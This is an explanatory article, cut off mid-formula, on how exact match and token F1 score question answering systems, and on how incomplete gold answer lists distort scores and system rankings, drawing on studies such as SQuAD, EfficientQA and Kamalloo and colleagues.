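# Exact match and token F1 for scoring generated answers when the gold answer list is incomplete

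## How do exact match and token F1 score an answer?

Researchers test question answering systems on datasets of questions in ordinary language, with answers that people have written or marked. Each answer the dataset lists as correct is a gold answer (many papers say "reference answer"), and all the gold answers for one question make up its gold answer list. A short program compares the system's output, called the model answer, with this list and returns a number.

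Exact match (EM) is 1 if the model's answer is identical to a gold answer after light cleaning, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of words the model's answer shares with a gold answer.

EM and token F1 became standard when most question answering systems were extractive, meaning that they copied a span of text word for word from a passage they were given. Generative systems, including large language models, write their answers freely, with or without a passage to consult. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes how the field moved to generative systems but kept the scoring it had borrowed from reading comprehension. A generative system can answer correctly in words that aren't on the gold list. The list is then incomplete for that question, and EM and token F1 can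 give the same correct answer quite different scores.

### The computation, step by step

The scoring code first has to find the answer in a generative system's output, because models often reason at length before answering and only the last few words should count. *Rank4Gen* (2026), a paper on choosing documents for a language model to read, has the model write "Answer:" before its answer, and the code keeps whatever follows the last occurrence of that label.

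Normalisation comes next, and the code applies it to the model answer and the gold answers alike. The usual recipe has four operations:

1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. Collapse repeated spaces into one.

"The Eiffel Tower." becomes "eiffel tower", and "U.S." becomes "us". For EM, hardly anything remains to be done. The code checks whether the normalised model answer is the same string as any normalised gold answer:

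EM = 1 if the two strings are identical for at least one gold answer, otherwise 0

Token F1 needs one more operation, splitting each string into tokens. In the standard English version a token is whatever stands between two spaces, so in practice a word. The code then counts the shared words. It treats each answer as a multiset, or bag, which means that it ignores the order of the words but keeps track of how often each one occurs. For every word it takes the smaller of the two counts, and it adds these up. From the total follow two fractions and their harmonic mean:

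precision = shared words / words in the model answer

recall = shared words / words in the gold answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Putting the two fractions into the last line and simplifying gives a form that is easier to use by hand:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the model answer + words in the gold answer)

If the answers share no word, the harmonic mean would divide zero by zero, so the code returns 0. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) states this convention along with the formulas.

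Token F1 compares bags of words, so it ignores word order but counts repeated words. "Cook, Tim" has an F1 of 1 and an EM of 0 against the gold answer "Tim Cook", because only the order differs. "New York, New York" has an F1 of 0.67 against "New York", because only two of its four words count as matches, which gives a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/2. If the code compared sets of words instead, the F1 would be 1.

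When the list holds several gold answers, the code scores the model answer against each of them and keeps the best result. The score for the whole dataset is then the plain average over questions, usually multiplied by 100. A question with a ten-word gold answer therefore weighs exactly as much as a question with a one-word gold answer. (The "Macro-F1" that papers report for multiple-choice tests is a different quantity. It averages over answer classes and has nothing to do with shared words. Zhu and colleagues use both, on different benchmarks.)

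*What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) gives an example from Natural Questions, a widely used dataset. The question "Who is the Chief Executive Officer of Apple?" had only one gold answer, "Timothy Donald Cook". An extractive model answered "Tim Cook", which was correct at the time. After normalisation, the answers are "tim cook" and "timothy donald cook". The strings differ, so EM is 0. They share only the token "cook", since "tim" and "timothy" are different tokens. Precision is therefore 1/2, recall is 1/3, and F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

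So a fully correct answer gets no credit from EM and only 0.4 from F1. The 0.4 reflects how many words the two versions of the name share, not how likely the answer is to be right. With a three-word gold answer and a two-word model answer, F1 can only be 0, 0.4 or 0.8. When both answers are one word, F1 can only be 0 or 1, and it equals EM. F1 is never lower than EM, because identical strings share all their words.

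If "Tim Cook" had also been on the list, both scores would have been 1. Under the best-answer rule, adding a gold answer can raise a question's score but never lower it. *Rank4Gen* instead averages over the gold answers, so a longer list can lower the score. For example, the model answer "Timothy Donald Cook" gets an EM and F1 of 1 when that name is the only gold answer. If "Tim Cook" is added to the list, averaging lowers EM to 0.5 and F1 to 0.7, although the model answer is still correct. Anyone who plans to repair an incomplete list should first check which rule the scoring code uses.

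### The normaliser and the tokeniser are part of the score

The token F1 formula only counts tokens, so a system's score also depends on the code that cleans the text and splits it into tokens. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) makes this explicit by including the tokenisation function in its definition of token F1.

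*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the gold answer is "Sweden" and the model answer is "The country is Sweden". The paper reports an F1 of 0.40, which is the score if "the" is kept. The answers share one word and have five words in total, so F1 is 2 × 1/5. The standard recipe deletes "the", which raises F1 to 2/4, or 0.50. Some papers remove a longer list of common words. If that list includes "is", the model answer has two words left and F1 rises to 0.67. EM is 0 in all three cases.

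Punctuation causes similar trouble. Bulian and colleagues cite a question about whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, with the gold answer "Napoleon's" and the model answer "Napoleon". Deleting the apostrophe produces "napoleons", which doesn't match "napoleon", so F1 is 0. A tokeniser that splits off the possessive ending would divide the gold answer into two tokens, one of which matches, for an F1 of 0.67. The standard recipe also turns "s-block" into "sblock", which has no token in common with "s block". *PAIR* (2026), a paper on memory-efficient inference, replaces hyphens with spaces instead, so the two spellings match.

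The largest differences appear outside English. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a tokeniser that splits at spaces turns a whole answer into a single token, and F1 can then only be 0 or 1, like EM. *Rank4Gen* avoids this by counting shared characters for Chinese answers. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026), a benchmark with questions and evidence in 24 languages, reports that changing the normaliser and tokeniser raised overall F1 by about 3 points and F1 on Chinese by 22 to 26 points, while EM hardly moved. Many papers present new methods with smaller gains than these. F1 scores from different papers are comparable only if the scoring code cleans and splits text in the same way.

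### From answer patterns to SQuAD

Researchers knew well before language models that answers are difficult to score automatically. In the late 1990s the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, added a question answering track in which human assessors judged the answers. The organisers wanted to reuse the questions later without calling the assessors back. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) explains why this is harder than for document search. A search engine returns documents with fixed identifiers that a program can look up in a list of relevant documents. Answers have no identifiers, and a new string may differ from every string an assessor has seen. As an approximation, Voorhees and Tice matched answers against string patterns, and they acknowledged the limits of this method. One pattern can cover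 several wordings. For example, a pattern for the Apple question could accept "Cook" after "Tim", "Timothy" or "Timothy Donald".

Counting shared words goes back to the same evaluations. In 1999, Breck, Burger and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation computed word precision and recall against a human-written answer key in *A Sys Called Qanda*. They reduced words to their stems and ignored very common ones. Where the key held several alternatives, they used the one with the best F measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. However, they did not use F1 as the final score. They compared recall alone with the judges' decisions and found a correlation of 0.84. They left precision out because it added little when all the responses were roughly the same length (TREC asked for strings of 50 or 250 bytes). Precision becomes important when systems can vary the length of their answers.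 The follow-up, *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* (2000), also scored answers by recall.

The version in use today comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) collected 107,785 questions on Wikipedia articles, each with a span of the article as its answer. It defined both scores much as above. Both ignore punctuation and articles, and F1 treats answers as bags of tokens. Each question gets its score from the best-matching gold answer, and the scores are then averaged over questions.

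The choice suited that dataset because the system and the annotators copied from the same paragraph, so they nearly always used the same name for the same thing. Their answers could still differ in where the span began and ended. To account for this, the dataset includes at least two additional answers for every question in the development and test sets, so the gold list contains several versions of the span.

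"SQuAD: 100,000+ Questions for Machine Comprehension of Text" also measured human performance by treating the second person's answer to each question as a system's output and scoring it against the other people's answers. On the test set, people reached an EM of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8. Most mismatches came from phrases that one person included and another left out, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". EM gives this pair 0. F1 gives it 0.67, because the answers share two words and have two and four words once "the" is removed. Partial credit is reasonable here, since both people found the right place in the text. It did little to change the gap between people and machines, as the paper's baseline system scored 40.4 on EM and 51.0 on F1, about 36 points below people on each.

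Having several annotators helps much less when a system chooses its own words. Si and colleagues point out that different annotators of Natural Questions might mark "Lenin" or "Chairman Lenin" in a passage, but nobody expects them to add "Vladimir Ilyich Ulyanov". Adding annotators who work from the same passage produces more versions of the same span, but seldom an alias (another name for the same thing) unless the passage contains it.

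In 2022 Bulian and colleagues wrote that research on question answering relied almost exclusively on EM and token F1. By 2026 researchers often report other measures as well, but they still routinely use both scores, mostly for systems that generate their answers, even though the conditions that suited the scores no longer hold. In November 2026 Zhu and colleagues reported both for language models on QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in conversation. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses EM as the main score on eight sets of questions about images and adds token F1 in an appendix. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of Indonesian questions on clinical nutrition, reports both alongside a language model's ratings, even though removing English articles turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin". *PAIR* uses token F1 on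 all four of its benchmarks, including LooGLE, which did not originally use it.

Chen and colleagues replaced token F1 with a language model judge on their question-answering benchmarks because token F1 mis-scores long answers.

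## What does an incomplete answer list do to scores and to the ranking of systems?

Gold answer lists are short because of how researchers collect them. For Natural Questions, the dataset with the Apple example, Google took questions people had typed into its search engine, and annotators marked the answers in Wikipedia pages. Researchers who test generative systems often use an open-domain version, in which the system sees the question but not the page. According to *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021), researchers made this version by keeping the questions with an answer of up to five tokens and discarding the pages. One annotator answered each training question, and five answered each development question.

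A list therefore tends to contain the answers a few people found on one page, and seldom includes aliases the page doesn't use. Another page may support a different answer. Google Research's *Presenting a Challenge and Workshop in Efficient Open-Domain Question Answering* gives the example "What type of car is a Jeep considered?", for which both "off-road vehicles" and "crossover SUVs" are valid. These answers share no words, so if only one is on the list, the other scores 0 on both EM and token F1.

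Questions can also be ambiguous, and Min and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about half of those in Natural Questions are. The answers to some questions, such as "who won the last season of bake-off", change over time, but the list keeps the answer that was right when the annotators worked.

### The EfficientQA competition

EfficientQA was a contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. Teams built systems to answer questions from Natural Questions within a memory limit, and the organisers ranked the systems by EM on a hidden test set with up to five gold answers per question. The organisers expected these answer lists to be incomplete, so they also had human raters judge the leading systems' answers.

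Three raters judged each answer. They worked out what the question meant, with a web search if necessary, and then called the answer "definitely correct", "possibly correct" (right under some reading of the question) or "definitely incorrect". Of the answers that matched no gold answer, the raters found 13% definitely correct and a further 17% possibly correct. Counting only the definitely correct ones raised the accuracy of most systems by 17 to 25% of its original value, and that of NAVER RDR by 32%.

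Because the gains were uneven, two pairs of systems switched order. Under the 500 MiB limit, UCLNLP-FB, from University College London and Facebook, beat NAVER RDR on EM by 33.4 to 32.1, but the raters put NAVER RDR ahead by 42.2 to 39.4. In the track without a memory limit, Microsoft's UnitedQA led Facebook's Hybrid system by 0.1 points on EM but trailed it by 1.6 points with the raters. Both EM leads were small, and Min and colleagues warn that a lead of about one point or less may not hold under human evaluation.

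Human ratings also have some noise. Two raters agreed in 86% of cases on whether an answer was definitely correct. For "who has the most superbowl rings", the three raters gave three different verdicts on "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is right if the question is about teams. But ambiguity had little effect on the human ranking of systems. When only the unambiguous questions were counted, roughly half of the total, the order stayed the same except for two systems less than a point apart.

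### Twelve systems on 301 questions

The EfficientQA systems had mostly trained on Natural Questions or stored its answers, so they had learned to answer in its short style. Large language models had not learned this style, and Kamalloo and colleagues measured how they scored.

They drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 in the open-domain test set and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten were built for the task and looked up passages in Wikipedia. The other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) with two different prompts, both answering without looking up passages. The zero-shot prompt contained only the question, while the few-shot prompt also included 64 training questions with their gold answers as examples of typical answers.

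The 12 systems produced 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the paper's authors judged each pair as correct or incorrect. They could use a search engine, but they did not know which system had produced an answer or whether it was a gold answer. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date, and a third person decided these. Kamalloo and colleagues then added every accepted answer to the gold list and computed accuracy again. Five of the 12 systems scored as follows, in percent:

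| System | EM | Token F1 | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| FiD-KD (writes an answer from retrieved passages) | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² (same approach, trained as one system) | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| DPR (copies a span from a retrieved passage) | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |

The two InstructGPT set-ups ranked at the bottom of the 12 systems on EM. By human judgement, the few-shot set-up came first and the zero-shot one tied for fourth, while DPR dropped from tenth to last. Token F1 narrowed the gaps but still ranked both InstructGPT set-ups at the bottom. The few-shot set-up was 12 points behind DPR on EM and about 2 points behind on F1, although human judges scored it 17 points higher.

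It is clearer that the ranking changed than which system came first. The few-shot set-up led FiD-KD and EMDR² by about eight questions out of 301, and another sample could have reversed that lead. It led DPR by about 51 questions.

Kamalloo and colleagues summarise the disagreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two rankings order each pair of systems. Tau is 1 if every pair is in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Tau with the human ranking was 0.23 for EM and 0.37 for token F1.

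The published scores show that these low values come mostly from comparisons involving InstructGPT. Twelve systems form 66 pairs. EM puts 39 of them in the same order as people do and 24 in the opposite order, and the other three are ties. Of the 24 reversals, 17 involve an InstructGPT set-up. F1 reverses 20 pairs, including the same 17. Without InstructGPT, tau for the other ten systems is about 0.65 for EM and 0.84 for F1. So both scores ranked the retrieval systems tolerably well but could not compare them with a language model that phrased its answers differently.

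### Which correct answers go missing

The annotators accepted 493 distinct answers that matched nothing on the gold list. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by the reason for the mismatch:

| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| The question has many answers and the list holds only some | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a US government monopoly |
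| More or less detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the date of the 50th star on the US flag |
| Ambiguous question or wrong gold answer | about 14% | "K'iche" as the listed answer for Mexico's largest ethnic group, where "Mestizos" is correct |

Different names for the same thing, as with Ambedkar, account for only 9.3% of the 493 cases. In 11.4%, one answer had a word or two more than the other, as in "citizens" and "ordinary citizens". In 10.1%, the model put the gold answer inside an explanation, as in "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". The other cases in which the two answers meant the same thing include synonyms and differences in punctuation.

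In the other half of the table, the missing answer is often a different fact, not just a different wording. Two correct answers can give a location at different levels of detail and share no words. For example, "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" both answer the question of where the Citrus Bowl takes place. Token F1 and EM both give 0 here, but token F1 gives 0.5 for the date of the 50th star.

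Min and colleagues had found a similar mix in a smaller sample of 50 questions from EfficientQA. Among the definitely correct answers that EM had rejected, 60% meant the same as the gold answer, 20% came from an ambiguous reference in the question, and 14% differed in detail. For example, when asked which movie *Bring It On: The Musical* was based on, one system answered "2000 film of the same name", while the gold answer was "Bring It On". Among the possibly correct answers, only 22% had the same meaning as the gold answer, and ambiguity and the passing of time accounted for much more. How much EM lowers scores therefore depends on how generous the human judges are.

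### When the ranking survives

An incomplete list lowers every system's score, but this alone does not change the order. Suppose that a share A of a system's answers is correct. The miss rate m is the share of these correct answers that the score marks as wrong. If wrong answers never match a gold answer, then

observed EM = A × (1 − m)

When two systems have the same miss rate, both scores shrink by the same factor and the better system stays ahead. For example, systems with true accuracies of 70% and 60% and a miss rate of 20% get EM scores of 56 and 48, so the gap between them falls from 10 points to 8.

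If the miss rates differ, the order can flip. Let the system at 70% have a miss rate of 50%, perhaps because it answers in full sentences, while the system at 60% still has a miss rate of 20%. Their EM scores are

70 × 0.5 = 35

60 × 0.8 = 48

and the worse system wins by 13 points. In general, the better system (1) stays ahead of the worse one (2) only if

A₁ / A₂ > (1 − m₂) / (1 − m₁)

In this example the left side is 1.17, so the better system keeps its lead only if its miss rate is below about 31%. When two systems are almost equally accurate, the left side is close to 1, and a difference of a point or two in their miss rates can reverse their ranking.

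Token F1 needs a slightly longer formula, because correct answers can get partial credit and wrong answers can get some as well. If c is the average F1 of a system's correct answers and w is the average F1 of its wrong ones, then

observed F1 = A × c + (1 − A) × w

Mean F1 ranks systems by accuracy if all systems have the same mean F1 on their correct answers and the same mean F1 on their wrong answers, and the mean for correct answers is higher. A system that words its correct answers differently from the gold answers has a lower mean F1 on them, so it can rank below a less accurate system.

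Rearranging the EM formula gives the miss rate, m = 1 − EM / A, which is the share of correct answers that EM marks wrong. The formula fits the data of Kamalloo and colleagues exactly, because they added the accepted answers to the existing gold answers, so everything EM had counted as correct stayed correct. The miss rate is about 82% for InstructGPT zero-shot, 55% for InstructGPT few-shot, 31% for FiD-KD and 22% for DPR. Zero-shot InstructGPT would have needed a miss rate below 36% to overtake DPR on EM. Showing the same model 64 sample answers nearly tripled its EM but raised its accuracy by human judgement by only 4 points, so most of the apparent improvement came from a change in the style of its answers.

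The same explanation fits the swap in EfficientQA, though the numbers are much smaller. The miss rate was about 15% for UCLNLP-FB and 24% for NAVER RDR. These figures are approximate because the raters could also reject an answer that matched the list. UCLNLP-FB may have had the lower rate because it looked up similar questions in a database and returned the stored answers. The database included Natural Questions itself, so some of its answers already had the dataset's wording.

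### Equal and unequal miss rates in practice

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, provide a direct test, because they measured miss rates on two datasets with the same five systems. They collected human judgements on 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and published them as a dataset called EVOUNA. One system, FiD, had learned to give short answers, and they scored it with EM. The other four were language models that tended to answer at length. For these they used containment match, which gives 1 if a gold answer appears anywhere inside the model answer. The percentages were:

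| System | Natural Questions: human / string match | Miss rate | TriviaQA: human / string match | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 68.9 / 59.2 | 14.6 | 81.5 / 73.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 / 50.7 | 22.9 | 78.4 / 71.0 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 / 57.9 | 23.8 | 84.5 / 76.7 | 9.2 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8 / 61.8 | 21.9 | 90.2 / 82.1 | 9.4 |
| Bing Chat | 79.9 / 65.4 | 20.2 | 89.6 / 81.6 | 10.1 |

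On TriviaQA, the miss rate was close to 10% for every system. String matching underrated all of them by 7 to 8 points but ranked them in the same order as human judges, including ChatGPT-4 and Bing Chat, which were only 0.6 points apart. On Natural Questions, miss rates ranged from 15 to 24%, and string matching ranked ChatGPT-3.5 below FiD, although human judges scored it 4 points higher.

In Wang and colleagues' results, the human and automatic rankings differ on Natural Questions by only one of ten pairs of systems, a neighbouring pair, and are the same on TriviaQA. This is a milder difference than their description of the rankings as "significantly different" suggests. However, the automatic ranking used containment match. EM would have rejected nearly every full-sentence answer, so the four language models would have dropped far below FiD.

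The formula's assumption is not quite true in the same data. For ChatGPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, the formula predicts a score of 73.0 × (1 − 0.238) = 55.6, but the actual score was 57.9 because some wrong answers happened to contain a gold answer. For FiD, the prediction is off by less than half a point.

Miss rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study gives its judges different instructions. The miss rate for a smaller version of FiD on Natural Questions is 26% when calculated from the figures of Kamalloo and colleagues, compared with 15% in EVOUNA. Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators judged each answer without seeing a gold answer. For EVOUNA, Wang and colleagues had annotators judge answers against the gold list, even where a gold answer was factually wrong, and removed questions whose answers change over time. Correct answers entirely missing from the list were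 therefore less likely to be accepted in EVOUNA, and so less likely to count as misses.

These studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, but the problem persists with newer ones. In October 2026, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, in *CulturalRiddles*, tested 28 model configurations on riddles native speakers wrote in 51 languages, each with one short gold answer. Native speakers judged the answers given in 59% of all responses, an exact-match rule accepted a further 16%, and a pair of language models judged most of the rest.

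EM missed about 47% of the correct responses, a high rate given that the question writers were told to aim for a single exact answer of a few words. One German riddle asks what "the German 9/11", meaning the ninth of November, is called. The gold answer is "Schicksalstag" ("day of fate"). EM marked "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" ("the Germans' day of fate") wrong, but a native speaker accepted it. The matching rule ignored only differences in case, so fuller normalisation would probably have recovered some of the misses, though not this one.

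After human and model review, the accuracy of all but one of the configurations was 64 to 166% higher than their EM score. By the formula, these gains correspond to miss rates of about 39% to 62%. The effect was milder than for InstructGPT because the weaker models generally had higher miss rates, which widens the relative differences between models more than it reverses them. For example, a model with 80% accuracy and a miss rate of 39% gets an EM of 49, while a model with 20% accuracy and a miss rate of 62% gets about 8. The first model is right four times as often, but its EM is about six times as high. The order near the top still changed, with Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking rising from fifth place on EM to third after review.

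### Ranking systems and judging single answers

A score can rank systems correctly and still be unreliable on individual answers. If the score is wrong on the same proportion of every system's answers, the errors lower all the averages alike and the ranking doesn't change. Researchers therefore report the score's correlation with human judgement both at the system level, using each system's average score, and at the answer level, using the scores of single answers.

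*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) measured how well overlap scores agree with human judgements of correctness, both across systems and on individual answers. Native speakers wrote questions about facts that are well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but not abroad, and native speakers, including some of the question writers, judged the answers of several language models. The study used BLEU and ROUGE-L, which compare sequences of words, and chrF, which compares short runs of characters. Like EM and token F1, which the study did not use, these scores reward overlap with a gold answer. On text questions, their system-level correlations with human judgements were 0.73 for BLEU, 0.83 for ROUGE-L and 0.87 for chrF. Answer-level correlations were lower, at 0.48 for ROUGE-L and 0.59 for chrF. Both kinds of correlation were lower on questions about pictures than on text questions.

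This is the best evidence in favour of string scores on generated answers, and Libovický and colleagues attribute the result to the many names among the answers. A name leaves less room for rewording than an explanation does. Other conditions also favoured string scores. The study compared only a handful of systems, and the best one was often 15 to 20 points ahead of the others, a lead large enough to remain despite fairly large differences in miss rates. All the systems also received the same instructions, and the study had no contrast like the one between DPR's copied spans and InstructGPT's sentences.

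*VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) compared EM and token F1 with human ratings of individual answers in Telugu, a language of southern India. Five native speakers rated 400 answers from four models on a scale from 1 to 5. The rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.37 for EM and 0.49 for F1. EM is at some disadvantage here because it can only be 0 or 1, so it cannot follow a five-point scale closely. F1 can take values in between, but it did only moderately better. One question asked which regions of India cyclones often hit. The gold answer was "the East coastal regions", and the model named four states on that coast: Andhra Pradesh, Odisha, West Bengal and Tamil Nadu. Both scores gave this answer 0, although it is correct and more specific than the gold answer.

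## Can the answer list be completed?

The most direct remedy is to keep exact match and add the missing answers to the list. For names, a program can do much of this without annotators, because large databases record alternative names for people and places.

### Adding aliases from a database

Si and colleagues looked up each gold answer by name in Freebase, a database of people, places and works, and if they found an entry, they added all its aliases to the gold list. For "Sun Life Stadium", they added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park", "Pro Player Stadium", "Dolphins Stadium" and "Land Shark Stadium". They did not change the scoring rule.

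The system they scored finds passages in Wikipedia and copies a span from one of them. They ran it on three datasets, including an open-domain version of SQuAD:

| Dataset | Gold answers with aliases in the database | Answers per question | EM | Changed verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 72% | 1.74 → 13.04 | 34.9 → 36.4 | 48 of 50 |
| TriviaQA | 88% | 1.00 → 14.03 | 49.9 → 54.7 | 50 of 50 |
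| SQuAD | 32% | 1.00 → 5.60 | 18.9 → 19.6 | 47 of 50 |

Adding aliases made the Natural Questions answer list more than seven times as long but changed the verdict on only about 15 questions in a thousand, because an alias helps only if the system happens to use it. Human judges recover far more correct answers. In the sample of Kamalloo and colleagues, the accuracy of DPR, a similar system, rose by 12.9 points once the gold list included every answer the annotators accepted. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in their questions and in details of the system, but aliases seem to recover little more than a tenth of the accuracy lost to incomplete lists. That is about what one would expect if different names for the same thing make up 9.3% of the correct answers that EM rejects.

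TriviaQA gained the most because 93% of its answers are names of things that can have a database entry. Its figures also use a different source of aliases, a Wikipedia set that the dataset's creators had released. When Si and colleagues compared the two sources on TriviaQA, Freebase aliases raised EM from 49.3 to 51.8, while Wikipedia aliases raised it to 54.1, nearly twice the gain. SQuAD gained little, and only a third of its answers had aliases in the database. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that numbers and common phrases seldom have an entry, and that a gold answer may be spelled differently from its entry.

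Adding gold answers can never lower EM under the best-answer rule, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the scoring has become more accurate. A list of all possible strings would give every system 100. Si and colleagues therefore sampled 50 questions per dataset whose verdict had changed from wrong to right and checked them by hand (last column of the table). Of the five cases that failed the check, two had wrong answers, two were debatable and one had an invalid question. In one debatable case, the question was who sang "Tell Me Something Good", the gold answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and the system answered "Rufus", the band Khan belonged to.

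Aliases caused more errors when Si and colleagues used them for training. A program searched Wikipedia passages for any name on the longer list and treated each match as an example of a correct answer. In a sample of 50 passages per dataset, 48 of the new examples were correct for Natural Questions and 41 for TriviaQA, but only 31 for SQuAD. Ten of the SQuAD errors came from questions that ask for one particular name. For example, one question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club. The gold answer is "the people's club", but the database lists "Everton F. C." as an alias, which names the same club without answering the question. SQuAD has many such questions, probably because its annotators wrote them from Wikipedia paragraphs, and an article's opening paragraph often lists the subject's names. Such errors were rarer among the changed verdicts, perhaps because a system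 seldom answers a question about a nickname with the club's ordinary name.

A larger collection of names doesn't remove this problem. Huang (2022), in *'Tis but Thy Name*, gathered names from Wikipedia links. A link's text often differs from the title of the article it leads to, so the two are candidate names for the same thing. After filtering, Huang had about 5.8 million pairs. (The 11 million in the paper's subtitle include an equal number of deliberate mismatches, which Huang added to train a model to recognise equivalent answers.) Two annotators checked 50 pairs from a stricter version of the collection and found 2% of the labels wrong.

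However, the pairs of names aren't tied to questions, so they can't settle the Everton case. The filters also exclude many films, books and bands that share a name with something else. Huang dropped every article with brackets in its title, such as "Styx (Band)", because most links to these articles merely leave out the brackets. And some equivalent answers aren't names of the same thing. Huang's example is a "when" question, which one can answer with a year or with "During Super Bowl XXXI".

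Current benchmarks still have both difficulties. In *CulturalCrosswords* (2026), a multilingual set of crossword clues, a model gets credit for the reference answer or a listed alternative, but the list is incomplete, so a correct answer may get no credit. A listed alternative can also have the wrong number of letters for the clue, so the benchmark checks length separately.

### Writing gold answers as patterns

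A gold answer can also be a regular expression, the notation behind TREC's string patterns. For the Apple question one could write

`Tim(othy( Donald)?)? Cook`

where a question mark makes the bracketed part before it optional. In the same way, `(July 4, )?1960` accepts both answers to the question about the 50th star on the US flag. Patterns can thus handle dates, numbers and optional words, which a database of aliases mostly can't. But someone has to foresee each variation, and the pattern for the Apple question would reject "Timothy D. Cook".

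TREC's *Question Answering Collections* provides answer patterns for the questions in its early evaluations but describes them as only "a partial solution". *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation* (Lin, 2005) tested how well these patterns reproduce the judgments of TREC's human assessors. Kendall's tau between the official system ranking and the ranking by patterns was 0.82 for 2002 and 0.81 for 2003, below the 0.9 that NIST, which runs TREC, aims for.

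The patterns rejected some correct wordings and accepted answers that the assessors had refused for lack of evidence. TREC required each answer to come with a document that supports it. One system correctly named Jack Johnson as the first black heavyweight champion, but its document mentioned him only in passing. A pattern is matched against the answer alone, so it accepts this one. Accepting unsupported answers matters less in tests that don't require a supporting document.

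Kamalloo and colleagues tested regular expressions as gold answers on newer systems. They ran seven of their 12 systems on CuratedTREC 2002, a set of 444 TREC questions with such patterns, and had people judge the 1,872 distinct answers. The patterns ranked the systems in the same order as the judges, apart from the two InstructGPT set-ups, but underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

On Natural Questions, EM had been about 24 points too low on average, so the patterns look like a large improvement, but part of the difference probably comes from the questions. The set's curators had removed ambiguous and outdated questions, and the two annotators disagreed on only 8.0% of the answers, compared with 13.6% on Natural Questions.

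The test also included the original entries from 2002. Under pattern matching, the best of them, LCCmain2002, scored 88.1% and beat every modern system. Under human judgement, the two InstructGPT set-ups beat it by 1.9 and 2.9 points. LCCmain2002 may have had an advantage under pattern matching because, according to Lin, NIST compiled its patterns from the participants' answers, so the system's own wording probably helped shape them.

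### Pooling the answers of many systems

NIST's procedure is an example of pooling. The organisers collect the answers of all participating systems, remove duplicates, have people judge the remaining answers, and add the accepted ones to the list. Annotators then don't have to imagine which answers a system might produce. The human scores of Kamalloo and colleagues come from such a pooled list.

This works for the systems in the pool because people have judged every answer they gave. Their miss rate is zero, apart from errors by the judges. The 12 systems of Kamalloo and colleagues gave about five distinct answers per question, although most were built alike and used the same Wikipedia. A thirteenth system will add answers that nobody has judged. Any that are correct will be scored as wrong, so the system can rank below a less accurate one from the pool.

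Lin simulated this situation with the TREC data. Under TREC's strict score, an answer counts only if it matches a pattern and its supporting document is on a list of judged documents, which also comes from the pool. Lin removed from this list the documents that a system, or another from the same organisation, had contributed, then rescored the system as if it were new. The best system of 2003 fell from 0.649 to 0.446 and from first place to seventh. Better systems generally lost more.

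Lin removed documents but left the answer patterns alone, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to tests that score only the answer. The same mechanism still affects those tests, since an item that nobody has judged counts as wrong and a strong system finds more items that the others missed. In another check, a person looked up answers to 100 questions by hand, which should have given a score near 1, but the strict score was 0.53.

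An incomplete answer list can lower the scores of two new systems by different amounts and so reverse their ranking. Lin also tested this, by removing both systems' contributions before comparing each pair. For 2003, 245 pairs came out in the wrong order, and in 49 of these the official scores were more than 5 points apart. The largest reversed gap was 26 points.

Lin also considered building the document list in advance by searching for known answers, and some of his objections apply to answer lists too. Newspapers give the population of Nigeria as a census figure, a projection or a number rounded to the nearest million, and TREC's news collection contains at least two heights for Mount Everest. Nobody can list all such variants beforehand. The reliable way to maintain a pooled list is to judge the unlisted answers of each new system, so people have to take part in every evaluation.

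### Questions with several correct items

So far, the entries on a gold list have been alternatives, and any one of them was enough. Other questions ask for a set, such as all the films that won a certain award. For these, researchers often use answer-level F1, which has the same form as token F1 but counts whole items:

precision = matched items / items in the model answer

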